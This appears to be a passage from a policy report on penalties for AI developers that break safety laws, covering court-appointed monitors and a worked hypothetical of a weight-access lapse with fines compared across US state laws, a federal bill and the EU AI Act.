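The authority would do better to shorten the halt for a developer that has already stopped the dangerous activity. If the repair takes ten days, the halt costs $20 million. The authority could also recover the $20 million gain, and the developer would still lose less by reporting than by keeping quiet. This works only if a halt ends when independent tests confirm the repair. The authority should not end the halt while the danger remains, however cooperative the developer has been, or extend it as punishment once the danger is over.

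If a report is misleading, the regulator can't trust what the developer says and has good reason to halt the activity until it has checked the facts itself, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

### Court-supervised monitors

A monitor is an outsider a court appoints to check that a company obeys an order. This remedy suits a developer that repeats its lapses with new models, because the monitor continues to oversee the company when the model changes. California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction, so it could lead to the appointment of a monitor.

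Rite Aid's history shows why an order may need someone to enforce it. The company was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security when it ran its face recognition system. The FTC alleged that it had broken that order too, by carrying out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and keeping no supporting documents. The 2023 settlement added independent assessments of its security programme and a yearly certificate of compliance from its chief executive. These measures are cheaper than a monitor and may be enough for a developer that has broken its framework only once.

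Monitors can be expensive and unwelcome. A federal court appointed one for Apple in 2013, after finding that the company had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. Apple fought the appointment and objected to the monitor's bill of about $138,000 for the first two weeks. When the two-year term ended, the US Justice Department reported that Apple had never fully cooperated but had improved its compliance programme enough for the monitoring to end.

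The court should give an AI developer's monitor access to test logs, the release record and stored models, and require the monitor to report to the court every three months. The monitor should check compliance with the duty the developer broke across all its models, including those used only internally, but should not decide which products to build. The appointment should end after two consecutive clean audits of that duty rather than on a fixed date, because a developer could wait for a fixed date to pass.

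## A worked case from lapse to sanction

The maximum fine for the same lapse can be $1 million in California and $300 million in the European Union. This example follows a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual turnover from lapse to fine under current laws and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER bill. It then varies the report date and audit frequency.

No court has interpreted these penalty clauses, so "(untested)" follows each reading that a court could reject.

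### The dates

Suppose this case happens in 2028, when every duty in the Illinois law will apply, and assume that none of the laws has changed by then. The developer promises in its safety framework that access to its model weights will always require approval from two employees. On 1 March an auditor tests this check and finds it working. A month later, an update to the model comes with new access software that skips the check, and nobody notices.

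| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer passes its yearly audit |
| 1 April | An update disables the two-person check |
| 1 June | A second update carries the same fault |
| 15 July | Outsiders with one stolen password reach the weights |
| 1 August | A third update carries the same fault |
| 20 September | A log review finds signs of the intrusion |
| 24 September | Security staff confirm it |
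| 30 September | The developer restores the check |
| 20 October | The developer reports the intrusion to all the authorities, whether or not the law requires it |

The lapse lasted 182 days, from 1 April to 29 September, the last full day without the check. The outsiders had access for 67 days before anyone at the company saw a sign of them, and the authorities learned of the intrusion 97 days after it began. The clean audit doesn't help the developer, because the check failed after the auditor tested it.

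How late the report is depends on the length of the deadline and the day it starts.

| Deadline starts on | 72-hour deadline | 5-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September (first signs) | 27 days late | 25 days late | 15 days late |
| 24 September (confirmation) | 23 days late | 21 days late | 11 days late |

If the review on 20 September showed an unknown person opening the files that hold the weights, the developer had grounds that day for a reasonable belief, though this reading is untested. If it showed only unusual traffic, the staff may have needed the four extra days to form that belief. The fines below count from 24 September, which favours the developer.

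### Whether the developer had to report

In California, New York and Illinois, access to model weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have had to report the intrusion to those states if nobody was hurt. California's legislators added this limit during drafting. A State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

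The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, now sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people, as in the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100. The intrusion would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under either number.

In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights. If outsiders reached the weights but did not copy them, that probably still counts as such a breach. A developer that has not signed could argue that it owed no report, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm that has not occurred here. Both interpretations are untested.

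Only the FRONTIER bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, settles the question by making unauthorized access to weights reportable whether or not anyone copies them or suffers an injury.

### The maximum fine under each law

California can fine the developer up to $1 million if the lapse is one violation, or up to $3 million if each of the three faulty versions is a separate violation. How to count them is untested, but one violation is the better reading because the developer broke a single promise about a company system and the updates created no new duty to have the check. If the violation was complete on 1 April 2028 and the one-year limit applies, the attorney general would have only a little over five months after the report to sue, though both of those points are also untested.

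New York and Illinois raise the same question, plus the one discussed earlier about "subsequent" violations. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. For three, it is $3 million if the higher cap requires an earlier judgment against the developer, and $7 million if it doesn't. Whether it does is untested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes New York's higher cap as a penalty for "repeat violations", which fits a company that offends again after a fine better than one whose single mistake spread to three versions. But the statute doesn't use the word "repeat".

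All three states could fine the developer for the same 182 days, though this is untested. Illinois and New York both made the duties in their laws cumulative with those in other laws. The combined maximum fine is between $3 million and $17 million. If the intrusion had led to an injury, the late report would be one more violation in each state, and the range would be $6 million to $24 million.

At up to $1 million a day, the FRONTIER bill's maximum is $182 million for the lapse and $23 million for the late report. Both figures depend on the court's view of what continues:

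- The framework promised the check "at all times", so the developer arguably broke its promise again each day (untested). Had it promised only to test the check before each update, it would have broken the promise on three days, and the maximum for the lapse would be $3 million.
- A court that followed *Toussie*, the draft registration case, might decide that the developer committed the reporting violation once, when the deadline passed (untested). The maximum for the late report would then be $1 million.

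The bill bans similar state rules, so these fines would replace the states' own. State attorneys general who opt in to receive federal reports could sue for the federal penalty, though not while the US Attorney General is suing over the same violations. If the US Attorney General did not sue, the bill does not expressly stop two states from each seeking the full $205 million. A court would probably allow only one penalty for each violation, but this is untested.

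The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, here $300 million. The Commission cannot fine the developer just for breaking its own framework. It would have to show that operating without the check breached the developer's Article 55 duty to protect the model, and that the developer was at least negligent. This argument is untested, but negligence would be fairly easy to argue because nobody noticed for almost six months that a basic control was missing.

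The identity of the outsiders could matter too. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories of the Code must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. If a criminal group took the weights, the developer failed to meet a goal that the Code required it to set. If a foreign intelligence service took them, the developer could argue that its goal did not cover such an attacker, though this argument is untested.

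| Regime | Maximum for the lapse | Maximum for the late report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million or $3 million | None, not reportable | $1 million or $3 million |
| New York | $1 million, $3 million or $7 million | None, not reportable | $1 million, $3 million or $7 million |
| Illinois | $1 million, $3 million or $7 million | None, not reportable | $1 million, $3 million or $7 million |
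| FRONTIER bill | $182 million | $23 million | $205 million |
| EU | $300 million | Within the same cap (untested) | $300 million |

### Comparison with an $80 million fine

If the lapse was worth $20 million to the developer and the authority had a 25% chance of catching it, as in the early-release example, a fine would need to be at least $80 million to deter it. California's $1 million is 1.25% of that. The three states' combined penalties reach about a fifth of it under the readings of their laws that allow the largest penalties.

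New York's original penalties would not have been enough either. Under the old caps of $10 million and $30 million, listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, three separate violations would have brought at most $70 million in penalties.

The Commission could fine the developer $80 million, or 0.8% of its turnover. Under the FRONTIER bill, a court could impose the same total by fining it about $390,000 for each of the 205 days of violation, well under half the daily maximum. But the bill lists no factors for choosing a daily amount, so the developer could not predict whether it would pay $80 million or $205 million.

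The EU's maximum also depends on the company's turnover. If the developer's turnover were $1 billion, the 3% maximum would be $30 million, too little to cancel the gain. The maximum under the FRONTIER bill would still be $205 million, about a fifth of turnover.

### If the developer reports on 26 September

If the developer reports on 26 September, it meets a 72-hour deadline counted from 24 September, and the $23 million maximum penalty for lateness under the FRONTIER bill no longer applies. If the 72 hours started on 20 September, the report is three days late, and the maximum for lateness falls from $27 million to $3 million. The $182 million maximum for the lapse doesn't change, because the check stays off until 30 September regardless of when the developer reports. Prompt reporting therefore lowers the total maximum by only 11%.

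In the three states, the earlier report does not lower the maximum fine. The developer was not required to report, and its report gives the attorneys general evidence of a framework violation they might never have found. A lawyer who considered only the fines would advise against reporting. In the EU, the report would be on time under the Code, or one day late if the five days ran from 20 September. The maximum would still be $300 million. The Commission might choose a lower fine for a developer that reported promptly, but this is untested.

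The self-report credit proposed earlier would make a larger difference. The developer's actual report came 26 days after its staff confirmed the intrusion, so it missed the 21-day limit and would earn no credit. A report on 26 September would meet the limit and arrive about five months before the next yearly audit. On the sliding schedule, the $80 million fine would fall to $35 million.

The $45 million saving is about twice the bill's maximum penalty for the late report. To get it, the developer would also have to block all access to the weights as soon as it learned of the intrusion, rather than leave the check off for six more days.

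### If a quarterly audit finds the fault on 1 June

If audits take place every three months, the next one after 1 March is on 1 June. Suppose the auditors find that the check is off, and the developer restores it that day and corrects the second update before release. The lapse then lasts 61 days and affects one version. On 15 July the outsiders still have the stolen password, but they don't get in because they need a second employee's approval.

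The FRONTIER bill's maximum falls from $205 million to $61 million, and each extra day of repair would add $1 million. In the three states, the argument about counting versions no longer applies, so the combined maximum is $3 million. The EU cap stays at $300 million, although the Commission would have to take the shorter duration into account.

Quarterly audits also lower the fine needed for deterrence. In the earlier calculation, they raised the chance of detection to 75%, so a fine of about $27 million would cancel the same $20 million gain. The bill's $61 million is still enough, but the states' $3 million remains far too little.

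The bill would require checks every six months if the developer had spent enough on AI to count as very large, but they would have come too late. If its independent verification organization found the fault on 1 September, the lapse would have lasted 153 days and the outsiders would already have had access for 48 days.

The developer's own log review also shortened the lapse. Without it, and with yearly audits, the fault might have lasted until 1 March 2029, or 334 days. Under the bill, finding the fault in September instead lowered the maximum penalty for the lapse by $152 million. That gives a developer a strong reason to review its logs if it expects the next audit to find the fault. In California the review did not lower the maximum, because the cap for a single violation is the same after 334 days as after 182.

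### Which choice changes the result most

The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the other facts the same. The first three rows start from California's $1 million penalty for a single violation, and the rest start from the FRONTIER bill's $205 million.

| Change | Maximum before | Maximum after |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the fine at 3% of turnover | $1 million | $300 million |
| Count each day of the lapse as a violation | $1 million | $182 million |
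| Count each faulty version as a violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Audit every three months | $205 million | $61 million |
| Report on 26 September | $205 million | $182 million |
| Allow 15 days to report instead of 72 hours | $205 million | $193 million |
| Start the deadline on 20 September instead of 24 September | $205 million | $209 million |

The maximum fine depends most on how the law caps it. For this developer, a cap based on turnover allows the largest fine, but a fine charged per day would be larger if the lapse lasted more than 300 days. The rules on when and how fast to report change the maximum by a few million dollars, or by nothing if the law doesn't require the incident to be reported.

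Once the cap is high enough, the frequency of audits matters most. More frequent audits are also the only change in the table that would have kept the outsiders away from the weights. The states would need both a higher cap and more frequent audits, because quarterly audits with a $1 million cap would catch the fault early but still leave the developer with most of its gain.

A state could make the first change by adding one sentence to its penalty clause that counts each day of a violation separately, as the FRONTIER bill does. It would also need minimum standards for safety frameworks. Otherwise a developer could stop promising the two-person check "at all times" and promise only to test it before each update, which would reduce the maximum penalty for this lapse from $182 million to $3 million.
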